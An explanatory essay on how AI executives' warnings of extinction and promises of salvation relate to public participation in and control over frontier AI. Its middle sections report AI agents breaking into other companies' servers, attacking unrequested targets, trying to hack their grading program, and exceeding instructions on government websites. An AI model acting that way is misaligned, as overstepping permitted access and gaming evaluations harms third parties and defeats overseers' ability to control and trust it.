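# Existential-stakes rhetoric in AI development, public participation and control

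## What the terms mean and who now decides about frontier AI

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT. In 2015, some months before he helped found the company, he said that artificial intelligence (AI) would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" and that there would be great companies in the meantime (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman*). In September 2026, Altman and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the rival company Anthropic, warned world leaders that AI could outpace humanity's ability to control it (Compton and Lachter, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs warn AI could threaten humanity without safeguards*). The following week, OpenAI unveiled products that give AI more independence in everyday life. It was also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, according to Basu (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution"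 crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are frontier developers, companies that train the most capable AI models of their time. In 2023 the heads of all three signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and the companies still compete to build stronger models. If the heads are right about the danger, it falls on billions of people who neither work for these companies nor own shares in them. Their warnings therefore raise the old political question of how much say people should have over a risk that others create for them. The warnings may also affect how much say people get in practice, because a frightened public might demand a role in the decisions or might leave them to the experts who raised the alarm.

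### Threat and rescue

Existential-stakes rhetoric means public statements that a technology could destroy or rescue humanity, or permanently ruin its future. The word "rhetoric" implies nothing about whether a statement is true or whether the speaker believes it.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The definition includes a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow, even if nobody died, but not a war that killed a hundred million people if the survivors could rebuild. Most warnings about existential risk from AI concern superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental tasks. The mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965 how it might arrive. Designing machines is a mental task, so a machine that surpassed people at all such tasks could design a better machine, which could then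 design a better one. This loop is now usually called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build more capable AI, which then does the same faster.

Most of the feared disasters involve either a self-improving superintelligence taking control of people, or a rogue state or criminal group turning AI against them, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). The same report says "no one knows" how reasonable these fears are.

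The threat usually comes with a promise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) first wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and create "a world of abundance". He then warned that recursive self-improvement had begun across the industry, and that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. The threat alone would be a reason to stop, but the promised benefits are a reason to continue. Amodei also gives a reason for Anthropic in particular to continue, arguing that a company which declines to build may simply leave AI to authoritarian powers. In a sequel that November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", but added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

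The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds the hopeful openings frustrating. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he complains that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, but doesn't argue for it. The complaint has some force, because the case for building AI depends on the hopeful half of the argument. Readers who doubt that the benefits are attainable at an acceptable risk are left with only the threat, and have much less reason to accept the company's conclusion.

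A statement of this kind can be sincere, true and useful to the speaker all at once. Anthropic's prospectus for potential investors, which leaked in September 2026, laid out a path to a value above $2 trillion and warned that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Basu. The warning is useful to Anthropic because shareholders will find it harder to sue over a danger that the company disclosed. People at the company may also believe it. Evan Hubinger, one of its safety researchers, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" in the next ten years above 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. The warning may also be correct. Some critics dismissed earlier warnings as a way to stir up excitement about the industry, according to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down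 for safety* (2026). They may be right about the motive, but neither a speaker's motive nor their sincerity shows how large the danger is.

### From being told to being able to say no

"Society must have a say in how this technology is used," Amodei wrote in September. Having a say could mean any of four things. People are informed when a company publishes a report on the risks of its model. They are consulted when the company asks for their opinion but remains free to ignore it. They share in a decision when their votes or seats count towards the result. They can stop a project when it cannot go ahead over their objection. People can have either of these last two powers without the other. One citizen on a board of nine shares in every decision but cannot block any, and a judge who grants an injunction can halt a project without having helped shape it.

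Public participation means any way people outside companies and government take part in a decision, from giving an opinion to casting a binding vote. Public control is narrower, meaning the power of the public or its elected representatives to set, change or stop what developers do. A company could hold a public forum every week without increasing public control.

Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on citizen participation in its programmes for poor city neighbourhoods, wrote a famous article about this gap, *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*. Arnstein (1969) argued that participation is "a categorical term for citizen power" and that it is an empty ritual unless power is redistributed. The article reprints a French student poster that conjugates the verb "participate": I participate, you participate, and so on until the last line, where "they" profit.

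The ladder has eight rungs in three groups. Arnstein calls the bottom two rungs, manipulation and therapy, nonparticipation because officials use them to "educate" or "cure" the people who attend. The next three, informing, consultation and placation, make up tokenism. People hear and speak, and placation gives a few of them seats, but the powerholders keep the right to decide. The top three rungs make up citizen power. In partnership, citizens negotiate with the powerholders. In delegated power and full citizen control, they hold most of the seats or run the programme.

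AI offers an example for each group, though the fit varies:

- **Nonparticipation.** On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies concluded the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact on AI safety. The public's only role was to watch. Arnstein's own cases were worse in one respect, because officials there passed off a rubber stamp as participation, and nobody claimed that for the accord.
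- **Tokenism.** In Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI project, a roughly representative group of Americans proposed and rated principles for a model, and the company chose what to do with them.
- **Citizen power.** Hollywood's screenwriters struck for almost five months in 2023 and won contract terms that limit how studios may use AI in writing. That is partnership in Arnstein's sense. It governs the use of AI in one trade, however, and gives the writers no hold over what frontier developers build.

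One of Arnstein's observations about consultation applies especially well to AI. Surveys repeatedly found that poor mothers most wanted small playgrounds for their children, but most of the women had answered without knowing their options. Arnstein suspected that they might have ranked playgrounds lower had they known that free health insurance was possible. Whoever writes a survey makes part of the decision by choosing what to ask. An AI company can ask people in good faith how a chatbot should handle a delicate topic without ever asking whether the company should build a stronger model.

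*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) grades decisions from level 0, where a company or government decides alone, to level 5. At level 1, the public's conclusions only inform the decision-maker, who also chooses the question and when to ask it. At level 2, the conclusions take effect unless the decision-maker vetoes them through a procedure fixed beforehand, and at level 3 there is no veto. At level 4, the decision-maker no longer chooses when to involve the public, because a set event, such as the planned release of a new model, automatically starts a binding process. At level 5, the public's institutions also decide when and how such processes run. The paper describes Collective Constitutional AI as arguably a case of the public informing a decision. It does not treat a higher level as always better, because a binding vote by an unrepresentative or badly informed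 group can commit everyone to a poor decision. Arnstein's ladder measures who holds power and does not address that problem.

### Five decisions and who makes them

Company executives decide whether to build superintelligence, with money from investors and under boards that can in principle remove them. US law does not require a company to ask permission before it tries, and no electorate has voted on it. Some companies have added a check. Anthropic set up a trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, to elect a majority of its directors, and a nonprofit foundation appoints OpenAI's board. It is uncertain how far such checks can constrain executives. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 but took him back within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered them jobs. Some insiders also doubt that executives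 are free to choose. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety staff in September 2026, described colleagues who feel that their companies are "trapped in a race" because less conscientious people would take their place if they stopped, ABC News reported. Amodei has promised to stop if safe AI proves impossible, but Anthropic itself would judge whether that has happened.

**How fast to go.** Each company sets its own pace. Altman has said that development "should be slower than it otherwise could be", and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei disclosed a delay in training in late November. Rivals who agree to slow down together may break antitrust law, so Amodei has asked the US government to consider waivers. This gives officials a power over coordination that they lack over any single company's timetable. Pace also affects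 every other decision on this list. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* likens political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. If legislatures are that slow, a fast developer settles most questions before they reach a vote. Amodei accepts a version of this point and counts more time for public deliberation among the benefits of slowing down.

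**With what safeguards.** The companies mostly decide which safeguards to adopt, in the United States with the government's approval. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the September accord, which provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", while Basu summarizes its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and "police yourselves". *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start".

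California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety plan and report serious incidents, though each company writes its own plan. The European Union requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce the largest risks. The US government can also intervene at the point of release, through early access to models and export law. Inside the companies, executives can overrule their own safety staff. Basu relays a *New York Times* report that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Anthropic has now given outside evaluators nearly the same access as an employee. Amodei says they check whether the company keeps its commitments, report incidents and help assess how models are trained, but he does not mention a power to halt anything.

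**How models behave.** Company staff write the documents that set out a model's values and limits, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. Members of the public have contributed through occasional consultations. Legislatures can forbid particular uses, and courts hear lawsuits over harm that a chatbot has already caused.

By default, the gains from frontier AI go to shareholders and to staff who hold shares, and customers benefit so far as competition keeps prices down. Legislatures could redistribute the gains through taxes, as with any other income. Courts have redirected one portion. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a suit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Nobody outside the companies has an enforceable claim to the "world of abundance" in Amodei's essay.

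### What would count as an effect

A handful of companies make most decisions about frontier AI, and existential-stakes rhetoric may or may not have contributed to this. Finding out means asking separately whether the rhetoric changes what people believe about AI, what they do (how they vote, protest, invest or choose a job), what governments do, and who ends up in charge. An effect on one of these does not imply an effect on another. For example, people may come to believe that AI is dangerous and still vote on the price of food, and officials may act on a warning that voters never noticed.

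Timing alone proves little about whether a warning led to government action, as the September accord illustrates. Amodei published the call to slow down on 12 September, and the companies signed at the White House 17 days later. But in July OpenAI had disclosed that its models broke into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face, and Anthropic and Meta had reported incidents of their own by early August. Basu presents the accord as Washington's response to those failures. The government might have acted without any talk of extinction, or that talk might have made officials take the break-ins seriously. Separating these possibilities requires comparing people who heard a warning with similar people who did not, or a government's conduct before and after a warning that no incident accompanied.

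Who ends up in charge is the hardest question, because alarm can shift power in several directions. Amodei (2026) wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that it is "deeply unclear" whether our social and political systems have the maturity to wield the power AI will give them. One reader may conclude that those systems should be strengthened by giving legislatures and voters more power, while another may conclude that decisions should stay with people who understand the technology, many of whom work for the companies that issued the warning.

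## What AI developers say about extinction and salvation

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, brought the extinction warning to a wide audience years before ChatGPT. In August 2014 he wrote on Twitter that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". That October he said at MIT that "with artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon". He added that he was increasingly inclined to favour some regulatory oversight, nationally and perhaps internationally.

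Fourteen months later Musk was helping to build it, as one of the first co-chairs, with Altman, of OpenAI, a nonprofit laboratory that opened in December 2015. Developers still use most of the reasoning in OpenAI's founding statement. The founders wrote that it was hard to fathom how much human-level AI could benefit society, and equally hard to imagine how much it could damage society "if built or used incorrectly". They concluded that when such AI came within reach, the world would need a leading research institution that could put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest.

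In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it did. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for safety. The promise would typically take effect when a project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI itself would decide whether a project qualified.

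### Two weeks in May 2023

In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an OpenAI post from February 2023, Altman acknowledged that some people in the field think the risks of AGI are fictitious, but wrote that "we are going to operate as if these risks are existential". He also wrote that, because the upside was so great, it was neither possible nor desirable for society to stop developing AGI forever.

On 16 May Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". He asked Congress for an agency that could grant and revoke licences for the most capable models, and for safety standards and independent audits. Senator Richard Blumenthal read out a line from 2015 in which Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and Altman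 answered about jobs. Another witness, the scientist Gary Marcus, noted that Altman had not named his worst fear. When pressed, Altman said he feared that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world", which was much milder than what he had written in 2015.

Six days later he wrote more bluntly in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which he signed with his colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever and which cited "the possibility of existential risk". They wanted an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. It would inspect and audit every AI project above a certain threshold, and could restrict how a company used its systems. They also suggested a yearly limit on the growth of frontier capabilities. Models below the threshold would be exempt from this regulation, and they considered the risks of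 existing systems "commensurate with other Internet technologies".

On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement. It called for the world to treat the danger of human extinction from AI as "a global priority", as it should pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it, as did Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the start-up Inflection AI and now leads AI at Microsoft. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field, also signed.

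The sentence names a priority but proposes no action, so people who disagreed about what to do could all sign it. A longer open letter two months earlier had called for all laboratories to pause the training of the strongest models for at least six months. It said that decisions this important "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not sign that letter. Musk did, although he was already setting up his own AI company, xAI.

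### Bright futures and lighter rules, 2024 to mid-2026

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, from October 2024, is the fullest account of rescue that any of these executives has written. It describes AI that outperforms Nobel Prize winners in most fields, works alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei called this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thought it might compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, bringing cures for most cancers and a possible doubling of the human lifespan. He said he had put off writing about the upside partly because he disliked how some AI leaders talk about the world after AGI, "like a prophet leading their people to salvation".

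Altman's public tone also became more optimistic. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that the takeoff towards superintelligence had started and was less strange than one might expect. His view of regulation changed more than his tone. In May 2025, two years after he had asked for a licensing agency, he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a company releases powerful AI would be "disastrous" for America's lead.

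OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations*, published in November 2025, described two schools of thought, one that treats AI as a normal technology to which society can adapt and another that expects superintelligence. For AI at about the current level, the company wanted "minimal additional regulatory burdens" and no "50-state patchwork" of laws. The same post called the risks of superintelligence "potentially catastrophic", as Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks* recounts. OpenAI had made the same distinction in May 2023, between a dangerous future system that needs strict rules and present systems that need few. The systems it wanted lightly regulated in 2025 were far more capable than those it had wanted lightly regulated in 2023.

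OpenAI's own history gives one reason to doubt early alarms about AI. In 2019 the company held back its model GPT-2 because it was nervous about the effects on society. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, calls this "a misplaced worry" that led the company to release models step by step and learn from their use. But a false alarm about a weak model is poor evidence that alarms about stronger models are also false.

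In January 2026, Amodei returned to the threat in *The Adolescence of Technology*, which compared humanity to a teenager who may not survive growing up and called the coming years "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". He warned against "doomerism", meaning both the belief that doom is certain and a quasi-religious way of thinking about risk. He granted that AI might advance more slowly than he expected and that some or all of the dangers might never appear. He wanted governments to pass limited rules while they learned whether stronger ones were justified, and to pass stronger ones only if there was evidence of "imminent, concrete danger".

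The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that by June Anthropic wanted binding audits of frontier models, which went further than Amodei's earlier requests. By September, Amodei had evidence of danger.

### The call to slow down, autumn 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its training before Amodei asked the industry to slow, first after the break-in at Hugging Face that it disclosed in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, a post of 18 August, reported a second cause for concern, early evidence that the company's coming model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its own risk framework. In early September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that laboratories may need to slow down as AI does more of the research and becomes harder to monitor, according to Abdullahi's *OpenAI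 Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research* (2026).

*We Must Pace the Frontier* came out on 12 September. Amodei gave two reasons for the change in his thinking: recursive self-improvement, which he dated from about the summer, and the Hugging Face break-in. The agents' behaviour during the break-in alarmed him. They attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Little damage resulted, but Amodei assumes more capable agents would behave the same way when he warns of a swarm taking over the internet.

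Amodei said he had not wanted a pause in 2023 because researchers would have had no use for the time. Models were then too weak to deceive or scheme coherently, so studying the dangers of advanced AI on them was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models, however, misbehave in ways that researchers can examine. He argued that if a slowdown provided even an extra year or two, alignment research (work on making AI reliably do what people intend) could greatly reduce the danger.

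In an essay, Amodei proposed three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators a permanent place inside the company, as banks sometimes do with government supervisors. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law prevents this. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Altman and Musk both responded favourably, according to Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). Karpf agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but saw the essay as a reason to stop entrusting Amodei with so much power.

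On 23 September Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council. Stanciuc reports in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (2026) that Altman told the Council no level of catastrophic risk from AI is acceptable, called for global standards and said OpenAI would slow down. Both men also warned about power becoming concentrated among too few people, according to Open Magazine's *Sam Altman, Dario Amodei Urge AI Safeguards at UN* (2026).

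Within days OpenAI had paused again. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company's agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. In one case they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident" that it had additional safeguards, and expected to pause again. The company decided when to stop and what was safe enough to restart. When asked about a wider slowdown that week, President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

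Anthropic and OpenAI each published a further proposal on 30 November. In the second part of his essay Amodei turned the plan into an outline for US legislation with five principles:

- Developers must assess the risks of their models.
- They must submit to testing and auditing.
- They must take in embedded evaluators.
- A speed limit must prevent full recursive self-improvement, without human guidance.
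- Companies must pace the frontier as a whole.

Mowshowitz quotes two further conditions from Anthropic. A federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states can go further in most areas, and obeying it should not shield a careless company from lawsuits. This differs sharply from OpenAI's position a year earlier, when it wanted to spare most developers any state-by-state rules.

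Amodei also announced steps that Anthropic would take without a law. Lotz reports that after training each model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable. Anthropic had also delayed the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text, by at least six weeks. The delay was from November to January, according to a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). It gave Anthropic time to improve alignment and to guard the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. No incident had forced the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

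That is a fair measure of the commercial cost, but it looks smaller as a measure of safety, since six weeks is about a ninth of the shorter of the two periods Amodei had hoped for in September. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle de nouveau à ralentir le développement de l’IA*, stresses the other half of the announcement, in which Amodei asked Congress to impose the same kind of slowdown on all his competitors.

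Altman and Brockman open OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* by stating that people should remain in control of the future. They call this "both the reason to keep building AI" and the reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) describes the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Laboratories would agree on limits that loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman write that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future.

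OpenAI suggests using perplexity as the yardstick, a score of how well a model predicts text, with lower scores meaning better predictions. The post doesn't specify where the first limit should lie, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a short commentary with the same title as the post, calls it "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". This is a little harsh, because Altman and Brockman tie the first threshold to something definite, whether people can still monitor what models do. But the limit doesn't yet restrain anyone, because it has no number and no one to check compliance.

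### The argument for building it anyway

In most of these texts, AI developers rely on the same argument. They say that powerful AI is coming whatever any one company does, and that it could destroy humanity or save it. They consider careful builders better than careless ones and themselves careful, so they conclude that they should build it, under rules that they help to write. In a passage that Lawfare quotes, Anthropic has described its own existence as a "calculated bet" that it is better to have "safety-focused labs at the frontier" if powerful AI is coming regardless.

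The claim that superintelligence is "coming regardless" can mean that no single company can prevent it, or that nobody can. The first is a factual claim, and it is easy to believe while several rich rivals are trying to build it. The second is a much bolder prediction about what governments will do, and the companies influence those governments. The developers tend to argue for the first and then rely on the second. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders wrote that stopping would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail. That is mostly a claim about what society would have to give up, and whether to accept that is a political question. Amodei's phrase "infeasible and undesirable" also combines a forecast with a preference.

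The forecast has serious opponents, including Lifland (2026), who wrote *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects superintelligence soon. He would pause AI research as early as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume research only if that failed, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China. Trump's remark about brakes suggests how hard this would be under the present administration, but it doesn't rule out a later one doing it.

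The claim that AI could destroy us or save us is also factual, though nobody can yet check either possibility. Amodei holds that the chance of disaster depends on how people build the technology, and rejects the idea that AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. If the odds were fixed, a careful company could do nothing to improve them. He thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland doubts that they can do so quickly. He thinks a very small risk would require many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so probably an international agreement.

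No experiment can determine how small a catastrophic risk must be to be acceptable, because that depends on what people are willing to risk and for what. Altman told the Security Council that no level of catastrophic risk is acceptable. Amodei writes that "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero". If both are right, nobody should build superintelligence. Altman was more likely speaking loosely, but in that case there is still no figure for the risk that OpenAI would accept on the world's behalf.

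The case for careful companies building AI depends on how they affect other developers. Amodei's theory is a "Race to the Top", in which good practices at one company spread to others through competition for staff, customers and press. When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then take more interest in the practice. He concedes that this works best when a company is ahead and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic therefore draws others into two races, one towards safety and one towards superintelligence, and that this is not worth it if even the winner's safety is inadequate.

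The industry's history gives the worry some support. OpenAI's founders wanted a trustworthy alternative to profit-driven laboratories. Amodei left OpenAI because he feared that it did not take the downsides of AI seriously enough, as Lawfare recounts, and then co-founded Anthropic. Musk fell out with OpenAI and founded xAI. Each new company was a response to the supposed carelessness of an existing one, and each added a competitor. Their net effect on safety is unknown, because nobody can observe what would have happened without them. But any newcomer who trusts himself can use the argument to justify entering, because each company decides for itself whether it is careful.

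Even if all the factual premises are true, it doesn't follow that the company may go ahead. Even the best surgeon needs the patient's consent, and the developers' argument includes no step where the people at risk give theirs. The last clause, about rules the builders help to write, also mixes a claim about knowledge with a claim about authority. Developers know things that legislators need to know, but technical knowledge can't settle whether they should also have the authority to draft the rules.

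### What the texts offer the public

Nearly every text has something for the public. The table sorts the offers by the kinds of say set out earlier.

| Text | The public's part | Kind of say |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's founding statement, 2015 | Receives the benefits and reads the research | Informed |
| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | The same, with less publication as risks grow | Informed |
| OpenAI, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, February 2023 | "Public consultation for major decisions" | Consulted |
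| Altman's Senate testimony, May 2023 | Congress sets up an agency that grants and revokes licences | Can stop a project, through representatives |
| OpenAI, *Governance of superintelligence*, May 2023 | People worldwide decide "the bounds and defaults" democratically | Shares in decisions on how AI behaves |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Not mentioned | None |
| *Machines of Loving Grace*, October 2024 | Receives the benefits, while democracies keep the lead | None |
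| Amodei, *The Adolescence of Technology*, January 2026 | Governments pass limited rules | Shares, through representatives |
| Altman, *Our principles*, April 2026 | Democratic processes settle "key decisions" | Shares in decisions left unnamed |
| Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, September 2026 | Deliberates in the time gained, while governments help set limits | Consulted, and shares through representatives |
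| Amodei, Part 2, November 2026 | Congress binds developers, and states may go further | Can slow a project, through representatives |
| OpenAI, *People must remain in control of the future*, November 2026 | Society decides how far AI may exceed human intelligence | Shares, by no stated means |

The most generously worded offers of a public say in AI give the least detail about how it would work. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders wanted people around the world to decide democratically on the bounds of AI, and admitted in the next sentence that they didn't know how to design such a mechanism. In April 2026 Altman wanted key decisions to be made through democratic processes, "not just" by the laboratories, but didn't say which decisions were key. The texts that do describe a mechanism, such as Altman's testimony and Amodei's outline for legislation, give the power to Congress and agencies. This is public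 control in the ordinary sense, and much stronger than a forum, but citizens have no direct part in it.

The word "democratic" can also have a fairly technical meaning. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a policy paper of October 2026, uses it to mean rules on transparency and accountability, stronger public institutions to test models before release, better cyber defence, and pacing by laboratories and governments together. All of these measures could strengthen elected governments, but none involves consulting citizens.

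The public also gets much less say over whether to build superintelligence than over how to build it. The bounds and defaults of 2023 concern how existing systems behave. Altman's licensing agency could have refused a particular project. The November proposal comes closest to letting the public decide whether to build superintelligence, since a society that could set the limit could in principle set it at today's level. Yet in the same post, before society has been able to decide, Altman and Brockman write that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

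### Developers and investors who reject the threat

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio, was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025. He did not sign the extinction statement. In 2023 he called the idea that AI might take over the world "preposterously ridiculous", and in 2024 he dismissed talk of an existential threat as "complete B.S." He argues that current chatbots lack a working model of the physical world, that people will design later systems with goals that keep them in check, and that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate. He fears that rules motivated by concern about extinction could leave a few companies in control of AI, and favours publishing models openly to prevent this. He expects a great deal from AI, and has compared its likely effect to that of the printing press.

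Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI companies, promised salvation without qualification. In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, he called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error", arguing that machines have no evolved desires. Four months later, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, he wrote that slowing AI down would lead to deaths, and that those AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". This is existential-stakes rhetoric as much as Musk's warning about a demon is, but here the catastrophe comes from failing to build AI, and a cautious public appears to share the blame.

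Jensen Huang leads Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that frontier developers use. In June 2025 he said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says about AI, and objected in particular to the idea that AI is so frightening that only a few companies should build it. In January 2026 he complained that respected people had done damage with end-of-the-world stories out of science fiction. He describes AI more often as a new industrial revolution than as humanity's rescue. Nvidia nonetheless signed the White House accord in September. This doesn't show that Huang had changed his mind about extinction, since a company can accept voluntary controls for other reasons.

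Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has changed his position more than the others. In 2017 he said that people who drum up doomsday scenarios about AI were "pretty irresponsible", and Musk replied that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited. In July 2025 Zuckerberg said that superintelligence was "in sight" and promised everyone a personal version of it. He now acknowledged that it would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly. He didn't mention extinction. In his account, people would shape the future by using the product for their own purposes, and Meta would decide what the product could do.

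Musk, who once likened developing AI to summoning a demon, now holds a view closer to these optimists' than to his earlier one. By 2024 he put the chance that AI ends humanity at perhaps 10 to 20 per cent, and thought the likely good outweighed the bad. At the launch of an xAI model in July 2025, he said he expected AI to turn out well, but that even if it didn't, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen."

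## Whether the warnings serve the companies' interests

LeCun and Huang object that fear of extinction could leave a few companies in control of AI. Other critics suspect that executives spread the fear for that purpose. The suspicion is natural, since few industries describe their own product as a danger to everyone alive, but the warnings could have other explanations.

According to the strategic explanation, executives warn about AI because the warnings benefit their companies. Saying that a technology could end the world implies that it is powerful, which attracts customers and investors, and it leads politicians to consult the people who understand the danger when they write the rules. If this is right, the warnings should grow louder when a company needs capital or political favour and fade when they threaten sales. Executives should also sound calmer in private than in public.

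One explanation for the warnings is that the founders of AI companies feared the technology before they started them. They came from circles that worried about superintelligent machines before there was much money in building them. If this explanation is right, the founders' private letters should match their speeches, and the companies should sometimes accept real losses to reduce the danger.

An executive may sincerely fear AI while self-interest affects which fears he stresses and which remedies he proposes. In that case, we would expect his fears to be long-held and consistent, and his remedies to place little burden on his own company. Private papers in which executives mocked the danger would be evidence against this explanation, as would a company's campaign for a rule that mainly hurt itself.

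### How a warning can pay

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, argued in Undark in 2023, shortly after the extinction statement, that such warnings benefit AI companies in two ways. First, warning about the future costs less than fixing the bias and invented facts in present systems. Calo expected action on extinction to consist of vague white papers, workshops and donations to sympathetic laboratories. Second, the warnings serve as marketing. A business that hears AI could end civilisation may decide it needs the technology, and a government may decide it must not let China develop it first. Calo nonetheless thought that most of the signatories, some of them his friends and mentors, were genuinely worried.

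Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that both needs hype and feeds it. The critic accepts a company's claims about its product but presents them as a threat. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on products that can't do what their sellers claim, gives the example of a US senator who feared that governments would use emotion recognition to pick out dissidents in a crowd with great accuracy. The senator meant to restrain the technology, but such a warning also advertises it to buyers as effective. Vice's podcast *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applied the idea to AI doom, which it called the sort of thing people tell you "when they're selling something".

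The charge of criti-hype is strongest when the product doesn't work. It was easier to bring against chatbots in 2023 than against the models of 2026, which have broken into other companies' servers. A developer that now says its models are good at hacking isn't exaggerating. A warning that such models could lead to human extinction may still be an exaggeration, so critics have to make the charge against each warning separately.

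The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, makes a similar criticism of claims about AI's promise as well as its danger. Its 2025 report *Artificial Power* argues that the term "artificial general intelligence" presents a complicated set of technical questions as a single imminent and inevitable future, which suits the companies that say they are building it.

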